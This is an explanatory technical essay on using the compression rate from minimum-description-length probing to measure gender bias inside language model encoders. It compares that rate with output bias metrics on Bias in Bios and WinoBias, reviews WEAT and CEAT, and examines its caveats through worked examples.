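# Compression rate as a measure of bias in language model representations, and whether it predicts biased outputs

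## Biased outputs and biased representations

The compression rate measures how easily a small classifier can learn people's gender from the vectors of numbers inside a language model. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) proposed it as a measure of gender bias. They checked whether models with a high rate also produce unequal outputs for women and men, because earlier measures of bias in a model's vectors had predicted bias in its outputs poorly.

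The models are text classifiers with two parts. The encoder, a language model such as RoBERTa, turns a text into a representation, which is a list of several hundred numbers. The classification layer turns that representation into a probability for each possible answer. The whole classifier is *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *x* is the text, *g* the encoder and *f* the classification layer. Developers usually start with an encoder already trained on a large body of general text, add a new classification layer, and train the two together on examples of the task, which is called fine-tuning.

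Extrinsic bias is unequal treatment of groups in the outputs of *f*. Measuring it typically requires a task, the correct answers, and each person's protected attribute (here gender, which nearly all of this work records as female or male). Intrinsic bias is bias in the representations produced by *g*, and measuring it doesn't require task answers. Neither kind of bias necessarily leads to the other. A classification layer can give no weight to gender information in the representation, and it can also acquire its own bias from unbalanced training data.

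In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) illustrate the difference between biased outputs and biased representations with an imagined system that filters job applications. If the system picks out qualified men more often than qualified women, it clearly causes harm, because employers overlook qualified women. If a researcher instead finds that men's names lie closer to career words than women's names do in the system's vector space, that alone doesn't show who would be harmed or how.

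### Biographies and pronouns

Most of the evidence on the compression rate comes from two datasets. One is *Bias in Bios*, a collection of online biographies by De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019). They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The classifier has to predict the occupation from the biography without its first sentence. The gender label comes from the pronouns in the text. People often write their own biographies in the third person, so the pronoun is probably the subject's own choice, though De-Arteaga and colleagues concede that a two-way label erases anyone it does not fit.

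Many of the occupations are heavily skewed towards one gender. Women make up 91% of the nurses in the dataset, 15% of the surgeons and 10% of the rappers. Classifiers trained on the dataset amplify the imbalance. A simple classifier that only used which words occur in a biography correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it identified correctly, so a recruiter relying on it would see a pool even more male than the profession. To reduce bias, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", which they call scrubbing. This narrowed the gaps without closing them. A neural network could still predict the subject's gender from the scrubbed biographies 68.2% of the time, on a sample where random guessing would score 50%.

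The other dataset tests coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presented WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that draw on 40 occupations. A typical sentence is "The physician hired the secretary because he was busy", which is paired with a version that uses "she" instead of "he". The pronoun refers to the physician in both versions. Women make up 38% of physicians in US labor statistics, so the version with "he" is pro-stereotypical and the version with "she" is anti-stereotypical. Readers need knowledge of the world to tell whom the pronoun refers to in sentences like this one, while in other WinoBias sentences they can also tell from the grammar.

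An unbiased system would do equally well on the pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions. Zhao and colleagues tested three systems of very different design and found an average difference of 21.1 points in F1 between the versions. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of correct links a system finds with the share of its links that are correct. On sentences where only world knowledge helped, the neural system scored 76.0 for the pro-stereotypical version and 49.4 for the anti-stereotypical one. Where grammar also helped, it scored 88.7 and 75.2.

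Each WinoBias sentence contains two professions and one pronoun, which let Orgad and colleagues treat the task as classification. Linking the pronoun to the right profession counts as a true positive, and linking it to the wrong one counts as a false positive. They could then apply the same bias metrics to both datasets, except that for WinoBias they measured each profession's gap between pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences.

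### Measuring unequal outputs

An invented test set of 100 women and 100 men is enough to show how the metrics work.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 20 | 20 |
| Surgeons whom the classifier labels "surgeon" | 12 | 16 |
| People in other occupations | 80 | 80 |
| People in other occupations whom the classifier labels "surgeon" | 4 | 8 |

The true positive rate is the share of actual surgeons whom the classifier labels as surgeons. For gender *g* and occupation *y*, with *Y* the true occupation and *Ŷ* the predicted one, it is

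$$\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y} = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid G=g,\ Y=y)$$

The true positive rate, the share of surgeons who are labelled "surgeon", is 12 out of 20, or 60%, for women and 80% for men, a gap of −20 points (women minus men). The false positive rate, the share of non-surgeons who wrongly get the label, is 4 out of 80, or 5%, for women and 10% for men, a gap of −5 points. Precision is the share of people labelled "surgeon" who are surgeons. It is 12 out of 16, or 75%, for women and 16 out of 24, or 67%, for men, a gap of about +8 points. The precision gap favours women even though the classifier gives men the label more often, so a researcher who looked only at precision would get the direction of the bias wrong.

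Three further metrics come from the statistical literature on fairness, and each compares whole probability distributions instead of single rates.

- Independence holds if predictions have the same distribution for women and men, whatever the truth. In the example 16% of women and 24% of men get the label, against 20% of everyone, so independence fails.
- Separation holds if predictions have the same distribution for women and men who share a true occupation. Among real surgeons 60% of women and 80% of men get the label, and among the rest 5% and 10% do. Separation covers the ground of the true and false positive rates together.
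- Sufficiency holds if a given prediction means the same thing for both genders. The label "surgeon" is right for 75% of women and 67% of men, while 9.5% of the women and 5.3% of the men without the label are surgeons after all.

Orgad and colleagues score each criterion by measuring how far each gender's distribution lies from the distribution for everyone and adding up the distances. For independence and separation they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. In the example it is about 0.01 for independence and 0.06 for separation. This divergence can become infinite when a model never predicts some occupation for one gender, so for sufficiency they use the Wasserstein distance instead. Because the two measures have different scales, comparing a sufficiency score of 9 with a separation score of 0.3 doesn't show which problem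 is worse.

A dataset with 28 occupations yields 28 gaps per metric, which can be summarized in two ways. One is to add up their absolute sizes. The other is the Pearson correlation between each occupation's gap and its share of women, a number between −1 and 1 that reaches 1 when the gaps rise in a straight line with the share of women. Suppose the gap in true positive rates is +10 points for nurses (91% women), +2 for teachers (60%) and −12 for surgeons (15%). The absolute gaps sum to 24 points and the correlation is above 0.99. If every gap shrank to a tenth of its size, the sum would fall to 2.4 points but the correlation would stay the same. A debiasing strategy can therefore easily make treatment more equal, which lowers the sum, without changing how closely the gaps follow existing imbalances, which is what the correlation measures.

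The make-up of the test set also matters. Orgad and Belinkov trained a RoBERTa classifier on the biographies and tested it on the original mix of people and on versions with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. The correlation for true positive gaps hardly changed (0.78 against 0.75), but the correlation for precision went from 0.71 to −0.80 or −0.89, depending on whether they balanced by repeating examples or by dropping them. As in the invented example, a classifier that has seen mostly female nurses assigns women to nursing too often. These guesses are mostly right when most nurses in the test set are women, but many are wrong when the test set is balanced. A bias score therefore depends on the model, the metric and the test set together, which matters when correlations with the compression rate differ from metric to metric.

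### Measuring bias in word vectors

The best-known intrinsic measure is older than RoBERTa. Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, in 2017 for static word embeddings, which give every word a single fixed vector. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology. WEAT takes two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, for instance career words ("salary", "office") and family words ("home", "wedding"), and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*, for instance men's and women's names. For each target word *w* it compares the average closeness to *A* with the average closeness to *B*, where closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

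$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{a})-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{b})$$

The effect size is the difference between the two target sets, in units of the standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{ES}=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname*{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

If career words lean towards men's names by 0.10 on average, family words lean towards women's names by 0.08, and the standard deviation is 0.12, then the effect size is 0.18/0.12 = 1.5. By convention, an effect size above 0.5 is medium and one above 0.8 is large. A permutation test repeatedly reshuffles the target words between *X* and *Y* to estimate how often chance alone would give a difference that big. The measure has known defects even on word embeddings, which it was designed to test. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender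 Bias* (2024) advises caution about its results, because Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

Models such as RoBERTa raise a further difficulty, since they give a word a different vector in every sentence. The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), by Wei Guo and Aylin Caliskan, deals with this by sampling. It collects many vectors for each word from real text, computes the WEAT effect size again and again with different draws, and averages the results, with less weight on the noisier ones:

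$$\mathrm{CES}=\frac{\sum_i v_i\,\mathrm{ES}_i}{\sum_i v_i}$$

Here *v*ᵢ is the inverse of the variance for draw *i*. Sampling is unavoidable because even two vectors per word, with five words in each of the four sets, give 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations. Orgad and colleagues used 10,000 Reddit sentences for each word. They kept only the test that pairs career and family words with men's and women's names, because no other test detected bias in RoBERTa before fine-tuning.

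### Whether the older measures predicted biased outputs

For several years, researchers used WEAT to judge debiasing methods, assuming that a lower score meant fairer applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, counted 34 papers at major conferences since January 2020 that relied on WEAT or its adaptation to sentences. They tested the assumption because they knew of no study that had confirmed it.

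They trained static embeddings with two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and used them in systems for three tasks: coreference resolution in English, tested on WinoBias, and hate speech detection on Twitter in English and in Spanish. They then lowered and raised the bias of the embeddings in two ways. They dropped up to 5% of the training text, choosing sentences that fit the stereotype (to debias) or defied it (to overbias), or they took trained embeddings and moved stereotyped word pairs further apart or closer together. After each change they recomputed WEAT, retrained the task system on the frozen vectors and measured the gaps in precision and recall (another name for the true positive rate). If WEAT were a good proxy, it would rise and fall with these gaps in all 32 combinations of task, word list, algorithm and output metric.

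Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that WEAT, a measure of bias in embeddings, correlated positively with biased outputs in very few conditions. In coreference resolution, word2vec showed a moderate positive correlation for both precision and recall, while fastText showed no significant correlation. In English hate speech detection, the recall gap rose with WEAT when the researchers altered finished embeddings but fell with WEAT when they altered the training text, so the pooled data showed no relationship. For gender bias in Spanish, no condition gave a positive correlation, and one gave a moderate negative correlation. For bias against migrants, the only positive correlation appeared in one narrow condition, and the researchers attributed it to noise. The Spanish results rest on fewer data points and on word lists the researchers had to rebuild because the existing translation confused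 grammatical gender with social gender.

Coreference is the exception, with the clearest link between biased representations and biased outputs. It is also the task where the two measurements are most similar, since WEAT, which measures bias in the vectors, and WinoBias, which measures it in the outputs, both center on common career words.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used only static embeddings and guessed that contextual models would do no better. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, tested this on 19 pre-trained models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The largest had 2.7 billion parameters, so the study is dated. For each model, they scored every group within gender, race and religion and measured bias as the variance of those scores across groups. They then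 correlated the intrinsic variance with the extrinsic variance across the models. The extrinsic measures were two classification tasks (detecting toxic comments and hate speech) and BOLD, in which a model continues prompts taken from Wikipedia and a separate classifier rates the continuations for toxicity or sentiment.

CEAT did badly for gender, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.21. An alternative measure compares the probabilities a model gives to words after "The woman is" and similar openings. Its correlations ranged from −0.28 to 0.54. StereoSet, which counts how often a model gives a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite, correlated at −0.32 and −0.21 with two measures of stereotyping in generated text.

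Cao and colleagues suspected a mismatch. CEAT in its usual form compares groups with pleasant and unpleasant words, while most of the output metrics concern toxicity. They recomputed it with 20 toxic and 20 "anti-toxic" words, with these results:

| Output metric | Gender: pleasant / toxic words | Race: pleasant / toxic words | Religion: pleasant / toxic words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comment detection | −0.12 / 0.04 | −0.06 / 0.08 | 0.28 / 0.42 |
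| Hate speech detection | −0.12 / 0.17 | −0.05 / 0.49 | 0.23 / 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 / 0.91 | 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.56 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 / −0.46 | 0.67 / −0.18 | −0.42 / 0.38 |

With toxic words, almost every correlation with a toxicity metric rose, one of them to 0.91. Most of the correlations are still compatible with chance, because only 12 of the models could generate usable text, and with 12 data points a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.58 to pass the usual 5% test. Matching the groups and the source texts in the StereoSet comparison also raised the correlations, from slightly below zero to slightly above it, with p-values between 0.56 and 0.98. The direction of these changes supports the mismatch theory, but the evidence is weak.

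Some of the trouble comes from the intrinsic measures themselves. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) examined methods that get a vector for a word by placing it in a supposedly neutral sentence such as "This is the nurse". The choice of sentence should not affect the bias score, but scores from different sentences correlated weakly, and those from "There is the …" and "The … is there", which use the same words, correlated slightly negatively. Scores also depended on whether the researcher used the vector for the word or for the whole sentence. When Delobelle and colleagues fine-tuned five models on Bias in Bios, one variant of WEAT correlated strongly with the gaps between women and men and other measures correlated less strongly, though five models are too few to settle much. They advised avoiding measures built on embeddings where possible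 and testing fairness on the tasks themselves.

That advice is sound for anyone who has one task and a labelled test set for it. It is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a debiasing strategy has changed the encoder or only the model's answers, which matters if others will reuse the encoder. Orgad and colleagues therefore altered the task's training data and measured the effect on both the vectors and the outputs. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had altered the vectors themselves and measured the effect on the outputs. Orgad and colleagues also compared versions of the same model, whereas Cao and colleagues had compared different models.

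CEAT uses general vocabulary from Reddit, and a name like "Sarah" carries hints of class and culture as well as gender. Compression rate is meant to be more specific to the task and to gender. It uses the fine-tuned encoder's representations of texts from the task dataset, and measures how easily a probe, a small classifier trained on those frozen representations, learns to predict gender. In experiments comparing the two measures, compression rate tracked output bias better than CEAT did.

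## How the compression rate is computed and which labels it needs

The compression rate is based on an idea from information theory, that a list of labels takes fewer bits to send if the labels can be predicted. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) gives the example of 10,000 binary digits that repeat 0001. One short instruction describes the whole sequence, while the results of 10,000 coin tosses have no pattern and take about 10,000 bits. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) applied this idea to probes by measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. The fewer bits it takes, the more clearly the representations encode the labels.

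### From predictions to bits

Voita and Titov imagine two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the representations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, but only Alice has the labels *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. Suppose they share a probe that gives each possible label a probability. There is then a code in which a label costs −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gave it. A label with a probability of 50% costs 1 bit, one with 90% costs 0.15 bits, and one with 10% costs 3.3 bits. The whole list costs

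$$L_p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

This sum is the cross-entropy loss that ordinary classifier training minimizes, so training a probe to predict the labels is the same as training it to compress them.

If Alice has no probe, she can treat all *K* possible labels as equally likely. This uniform code costs

$$L_{\text{unif}}=n\log_2 K$$

With two genders, that comes to one bit per person.

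But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, and sending him its weights would also take bits. The total has to include these bits, because a big enough probe could memorize the labels. Blier and Ollivier (2018) had shown in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that deep networks can compress their training data even when the total includes their parameters.

The online code gets around the problem without sending any weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's design, its random starting values and its training procedure, and they cut the data into blocks that end at *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to *t*_S = *n*. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code. Both of them train the probe on that block, which gives them identical copies, and Alice uses her copy to encode the second block. They then retrain on the first two blocks together, Alice encodes the third, and they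 go on like this to the end of the data. The total is

$$L_{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j\mid x_j)$$

where *θ*ᵢ stands for the probe trained on the first *t*ᵢ labels. In practice nobody sends anything. A researcher trains the probe on growing portions of the data, records its loss on each next portion, and adds up the losses. The compression rate compares the two codes:

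$$C=\frac{L_{\text{unif}}}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, used this ratio to study shortcuts that models learn from flawed datasets, and Orgad and colleagues reused their code to study gender. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, print the ratio inverted, with the online codelength in the numerator, but they also treat higher compression as a sign of more gender information.

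### Why probe accuracy misleads

Researchers usually score a probe by its accuracy. Voita and Titov used ELMo, a language model from 2018, to show how misleading this can be. ELMo's layer 0 gives each word a fixed vector, while layers 1 and 2 take the rest of the sentence into account. The probe had to predict part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb, for about 950,000 words. For comparison, they used a control task that John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised in 2019. In this task, every word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing which word goes with which tag.

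| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Compression rate, real tags | Compression rate, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 29.50 | 16.87 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 53.06 | 9.89 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 44.30 | 7.11 |

On layer 1, the probe was almost as accurate on random tags as on real ones, but the compression rates differed by a factor of more than five. Alice would need about 96,000 bits to send the real tags and 515,000 to send the random ones, compared with roughly 5 million using the uniform code. On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, but they still took far more bits (302,000 compared with 173,000) because the probe needed many more examples to learn them.

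Accuracy also depended on details of the probe. Voita and Titov tried ten versions, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones in eight of the ten versions, while the codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed was enough to change which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy. Hewitt and Liang had dealt with the problem by adjusting the probe until it did badly on the control task. Voita (2020) objects, in a blog post about the work, that nobody knows whether a probe adjusted on one task suits another.

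Voita and Titov checked their results with the variational code, in which Alice does send the probe's weights. Weights that need little precision take few bits, and training removes neurons the probe can do without. The rates for layer 1 were similar to the earlier ones, at 59.76 for real tags and 10.85 for random ones. Training cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 neurons each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones, because memorizing takes a bigger network.

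This is the only place where the technique overlaps with model compression in the usual sense, which means making a network smaller by removing parts of it (pruning) or storing its numbers less precisely (quantization), and only the probe gets smaller. Orgad and colleagues used the online code and a linear probe, which has no hidden layers, so their method prunes nothing and their compression rate is unrelated to the size of the encoder.

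### A worked example with 1,000 gender labels

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two encoders using 1,000 biographies, half of women and half of men. Orgad and colleagues end their blocks at 2, 3, 4.4, 6.5, 9.5, 14, 21, 31, 45.7, 67.6 and 100% of the data, which here is after 20, 30, 44, 65, 95, 140, 210, 310, 457, 676 and 1,000 labels. The code lengths per label below are invented.

| Labels | Encoder A, bits per label | Encoder A, bits for the block | Encoder B, bits per label | Encoder B, bits for the block |
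|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 1 | 20.0 | 1 | 20.0 |
| 21–30 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 31–44 | 0.8 | 11.2 | 1 | 14.0 |
| 45–65 | 0.7 | 14.7 | 0.95 | 20.0 |
| 66–95 | 0.6 | 18.0 | 0.9 | 27.0 |
| 96–140 | 0.5 | 22.5 | 0.8 | 36.0 |
| 141–210 | 0.4 | 28.0 | 0.7 | 49.0 |
| 211–310 | 0.3 | 30.0 | 0.55 | 55.0 |
| 311–457 | 0.25 | 36.8 | 0.4 | 58.8 |
| 458–676 | 0.2 | 43.8 | 0.25 | 54.8 |
| 677–1,000 | 0.15 | 48.6 | 0.15 | 48.6 |
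| Total | | about 283 | | about 393 |

The uniform code takes 1,000 bits, so *C* is 1,000/283 = 3.54 for encoder A and 1,000/393 = 2.54 for encoder B. By the last block the two probes do equally well. Both use 0.15 bits per label, as a probe would if it always gave the right gender a probability of 90%. Encoder A has the higher rate only because its probe learned faster.

To separate the two components, Voita and Titov suggest starting with the online codelength and subtracting the codelength that a probe trained on all the data would achieve. They attribute the remaining bits to learning. If the final probe in the example needs 0.15 bits for each of the 1,000 labels, its codelength is 150 bits for either encoder. Learning then accounts for 133 bits with encoder A and 243 bits with encoder B.

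The real probing set is much larger than the one in this example. Orgad and colleagues set aside a quarter of the nearly 400,000 biographies for testing and dropped some of those to balance the genders. Even if they dropped half, the first 2% would still be about 1,000 biographies. So the probe sees as many labels as the whole example contains before it makes its first prediction, and those early labels take one bit each to encode, whichever encoder is used. On biographies, *C* therefore depends more on how good the probe eventually gets, and less on how fast it learns from a handful of examples, than one might expect from the definition.

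### How to read the scale

With this schedule *C* can't exceed 50. Even a perfect probe, which would add no bits after the first block, would need the full uncompressed number of bits for the first 2% of the labels. In the example that is 20 bits, and 1,000/20 = 50. The number of labels and the number of classes cancel out, so in general the ceiling is one divided by the first block's share of the data. Voita and Titov start with a block of 0.1%, so their ceiling is 1,000. Their rate of 53.06 for part-of-speech tags is above the ceiling for the schedule of Orgad and colleagues.

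The schedule also affects rates well below the ceiling. Voita and Titov roughly double the training data at every step, so a probe trained on half of the data predicts the other half. Orgad and colleagues use smaller steps towards the end, so a probe trained on 67.6% of the data predicts the final block. If encoder A's probe learned at the same pace under Voita and Titov's schedule, the codelength would be about 312 bits instead of 283, and *C* would be 3.2 instead of 3.54. Rates from studies with different schedules are therefore not comparable, even if the encoder, probe and data are the same.

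The labels also need to be balanced for *C* to be meaningful. If 90% of the biographies were of men, a probe that always gave "male" a probability of 90%, whatever the representation, would use 0.47 bits per label on average. Its *C* would be about 2.1 without any gender information from the encoder. Mendelson and Belinkov balanced their probing sets for this reason.

Some readers may find the inverse, 1/*C*, easier to interpret. With two labels it is simply the average number of bits per label, 0.283 for encoder A and 0.393 for encoder B. Any two models come out in the same order on both scales (with the direction reversed), but the distances between them change. Going from a *C* of 1 to 2 saves half a bit per label, while going from 8 to 9 saves about a seventieth of a bit. The rates that Orgad and colleagues report for biographies show how much this matters:

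| Encoder | *C* | Approximate bits per label (1/*C*) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa after pre-training | 10.12 | 0.10 |
| RoBERTa with random weights | 5.61 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on the original biographies | 4.12 | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuned on scrubbed biographies | 1.70 | 0.59 |

On the *C* scale, the largest gap is between the pre-trained and random encoders. In bits per label, the largest gap is between the two fine-tuned encoders, and it is more than four times the gap between the pre-trained and random encoders. A relationship that is linear in *C* is curved in 1/*C*, so the choice of scale can change a linear regression's R², the share of variation that the fitted line accounts for.

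Averaging the compression rate over runs can rank two training methods in the opposite order from averaging the bits per label. If one method gives rates of 2 and 8 in two runs and another gives 4 and 4, the first has the higher average *C* (5 against 4), which suggests that gender is easier to extract. But the first also needs more bits per label on average (0.31 against 0.25), which suggests the opposite. This could happen with real models because the rate varies a lot between runs. For models fine-tuned on the original biographies, the rate had a mean of 4.12 and a standard deviation of 1.24 over ten random seeds.

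### Dependence on the amount of data

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) showed in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that codelength can favour one representation when there are few labelled examples and another when there are many.

They use an artificial task to explain the problem. Each input is a string of *d* binary digits, and the label depends on whether a hidden selection of those digits contains an odd or even number of ones. One representation is the correct label itself, flipped at random in a fixed share of cases. A learner that uses it does fairly well from the start but never improves. The other representation is the original string. It's useless at first, but after roughly *d* examples a suitable learner can work out the hidden selection exactly and make no more mistakes. The noisy label is therefore the better representation only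 when data is scarce.

The ranking of ELMo's layers on part-of-speech tags also changed with the number of labels. With 461 labels, the codelengths were 885 for layer 0, 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2, so layer 0 looked best. With 474,838 labels, they were about 92,400, 52,600 and 65,500, and layer 0 was clearly the worst. A debiased encoder could therefore look better than the original on 500 biographies and worse on 50,000.

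Whitney and colleagues proposed two measures that don't have this problem. Both need a target, *ε*, for the loss at which a probe counts as good enough. The *ε* sample complexity is the number of labels the probe needs to reach the target. The surplus description length adds up the loss above the target along the way:

$$m_{\text{SDL}}=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\big[L(i)-\varepsilon\big]_+$$

Here *L*(*i*) is the expected loss of a probe trained on *i* examples, and the brackets turn negative values into zero. With a target of 0.25 bits in the worked example, encoder A needs 310 labels and encoder B needs 457. Their surpluses are about 76 and 176 bits. Another 10,000 biographies would change both values of *C*, but these numbers would stay the same as long as the probes didn't get worse. If the data run out before a probe reaches the target, the method gives a lower bound instead of a misleading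 ranking.

For gender bias the target is hard to choose because nobody wants to deploy a gender probe, so no level of performance counts as success. Someone building an object detector, by contrast, may know what error rate is acceptable. Whitney and colleagues also concede that older measures may be the right choice in other settings, for instance if only a fixed set of data will ever be available. Orgad and colleagues are close to that situation because they always use the same dataset and schedule within a task. Differences in the amount of data therefore can't explain why one of their models has a higher rate than another, though the order could change with a much smaller or larger probing set.

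On small datasets, the order of the examples also affects the result, because an unrepresentative first block makes the probe's early predictions worse. Whitney and colleagues average over several random samples of the data to reduce this noise, while Orgad and colleagues repeat their experiments with many random seeds.

All of these measures also depend on the type of probe, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge. Voita and Titov found that codelength was stable across probe designs, but they tested part-of-speech tags, not gender. For occupation prediction, there is a good argument for a linear probe. The classification layer is also linear and reads the same vector, so the probe finds the kind of gender information that layer could use directly. A more powerful probe might find information that the layer can't use.

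*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer et al., 2022) argues that a probe should measure how much a representation helps a model learn a particular task, and develops a Bayesian method for doing so. Researchers often say that probes measure the "amount of information" in a representation, but the paper points out that this description leads to paradoxes. The compression rate is closer to the paper's goal than accuracy is, because it is higher for representations from which a probe learns quickly. "Extractability" is therefore a better name for what it measures than "information".

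### Untrained encoders

The 5.61 for RoBERTa with random weights is the hardest result to reconcile with using the compression rate as a measure of bias. Gender is easier to extract from this untrained encoder, which has had no chance to learn a stereotype, than from an encoder fine-tuned on the original biographies, which scores 4.12 and demonstrably treats women and men differently.

The likely explanation is that the biographies contain many words such as "she" and "his". A network with random weights still gives different words different vectors and mixes them together, so some trace of the pronouns remains in the probe's input. Fine-tuning trains the encoder to keep information that distinguishes occupations, such as surgeon and nurse, and can weaken other information.

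Other studies have also found that untrained networks do surprisingly well. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones. For part-of-speech tags, layer 1 then had a compression rate of 38.5, compared with 58.8 in the trained model and 24.5 for layer 0 alone. For coreference, the rates were 3.1 with random weights, 4.0 in the trained model and 3.4 for layer 0. The trained layers had higher online compression than the random ones on all seven tasks. For gender in biographies, the compression rate is also higher than in a random model after pre-training (10.12 against 5.61), but not after fine-tuning.

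Zakizadeh and Pilehvar build the comparison into their definition of bias. They also probe for gender on *Bias in Bios*, and they count a layer as biased only if its compression exceeds that of the same layer in an untrained copy by some threshold *δ*:

$$C_{\theta}-C_{\text{rand}}>\delta,\qquad \delta>0$$

Subtracting the untrained baseline removes whatever the probe can get from the text without any help from training. But it can also hide information that still affects the outputs, because a classification layer can exploit gender information whether it comes from training or from the pronouns in the text. When the definition is applied to the rates that Orgad and colleagues report, the pre-trained encoder exceeds the baseline by 4.51 and could count as biased. The encoder fine-tuned on the original biographies falls 1.49 below the baseline and would count as unbiased, even though its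 gaps in true positive rates correlate at 0.76 with the share of women in each occupation. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar themselves found layers in which the untrained copy had the higher compression.

The baseline doesn't affect comparisons between versions of one model. All the RoBERTa models share it, so subtracting it from each would leave the ranking and the regressions unchanged. It does matter for interpreting a single value, because a *C* of 4 on biographies doesn't by itself show that a model has learned anything about gender from its training data.

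### Values below 1

The compression rate *C* can fall below 1. On WinoBias, Orgad and colleagues report 0.83 for an untrained RoBERTa and 0.96 for the pre-trained one. These rates correspond to about 1.20 and 1.04 bits per label, while uniform guessing requires 1 bit. Mendelson and Belinkov write that *C* is always at least 1, which would be true if a probe never did worse than uniform guessing.

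Orgad and colleagues masked the pronoun in each WinoBias sentence and gave the probe the vector for a profession word such as "physician". The probe had to predict whether the profession is stereotypically male or female. Since WinoBias has only 40 professions, a probe could easily memorize them all. To prevent this, they sorted the data so that new professions enter the training portion gradually, and they tested the probe on professions it hadn't been trained on.

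Under these conditions a probe can do worse than guessing. If each profession has about the same number of examples, the first 2% of the data covers less than one profession, so the first probe may have seen only one of the two labels. If a probe gives "female" a probability of 10% and the next profession is stereotypically female, it needs 3.3 bits to encode that label. Enough of these mistakes push the average above one bit per label, and the compression rate falls below 1. A rate below 1 therefore means that what the probe learned from some professions led to wrong predictions about others. The pre-trained encoder may well associate nurses with women, but a linear probe trained on a few professions could not find a gender pattern that applied to the rest.

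Fine-tuning for coreference raises the rate on WinoBias from 0.96 to 1.98, whereas fine-tuning for occupation prediction lowers the rate on biographies from 10.12 to 4.12. This makes sense because a coreference system has to decide whether "she" could refer to "the nurse", so it benefits from knowing which professions tend to go with which pronouns. An occupation classifier has less use for gender. The labels and difficulty of the two tests differ too much for 4.12 and 1.98 to show that the occupation model is twice as biased as the coreference model.

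There is also reason to doubt that a probe with no useful information scores 1 in these studies. Mendelson and Belinkov tested untrained BERT encoders on several balanced sets with two labels, where the probes were right only 56 to 65% of the time. A probe that is right 60% of the time, and equally confident about every example, needs 0.97 bits per label, so *C* should be about 1.03. They report 1.4, close to the 1.44 (1/ln 2) that a useless probe would score if the program measured the probe's loss with natural logarithms and the uniform code with base-2 logarithms.

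Orgad and colleagues used the same code, and the same problem may affect one of their results. They report that a probe identified gender with 68.8% accuracy after scrubbing, compared with 90.7% on the original data. If its probabilities are well calibrated, a probe with 68.8% accuracy needs at least 0.62 bits per label, which limits *C* to 1.6, but the reported rate for scrubbing is 1.70.

A mix-up of units would explain both discrepancies, but the accuracy and the compression rate might instead come from slightly different probes. If the units were mixed up, the true rate for scrubbing would be about 1.2, and the two WinoBias values would be even further below chance than they appear. The comparisons between models would still hold, because the error would multiply all the rates by nearly the same factor, which would not change their order and would barely affect R².

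### Which labels the measure needs

Orgad and colleagues suggest that the compression rate could help to check a debiased model "especially when there is little or no testing data". This is true only in a limited sense, because the probe needs a group label for every example, even though it doesn't need the correct answers for the task.

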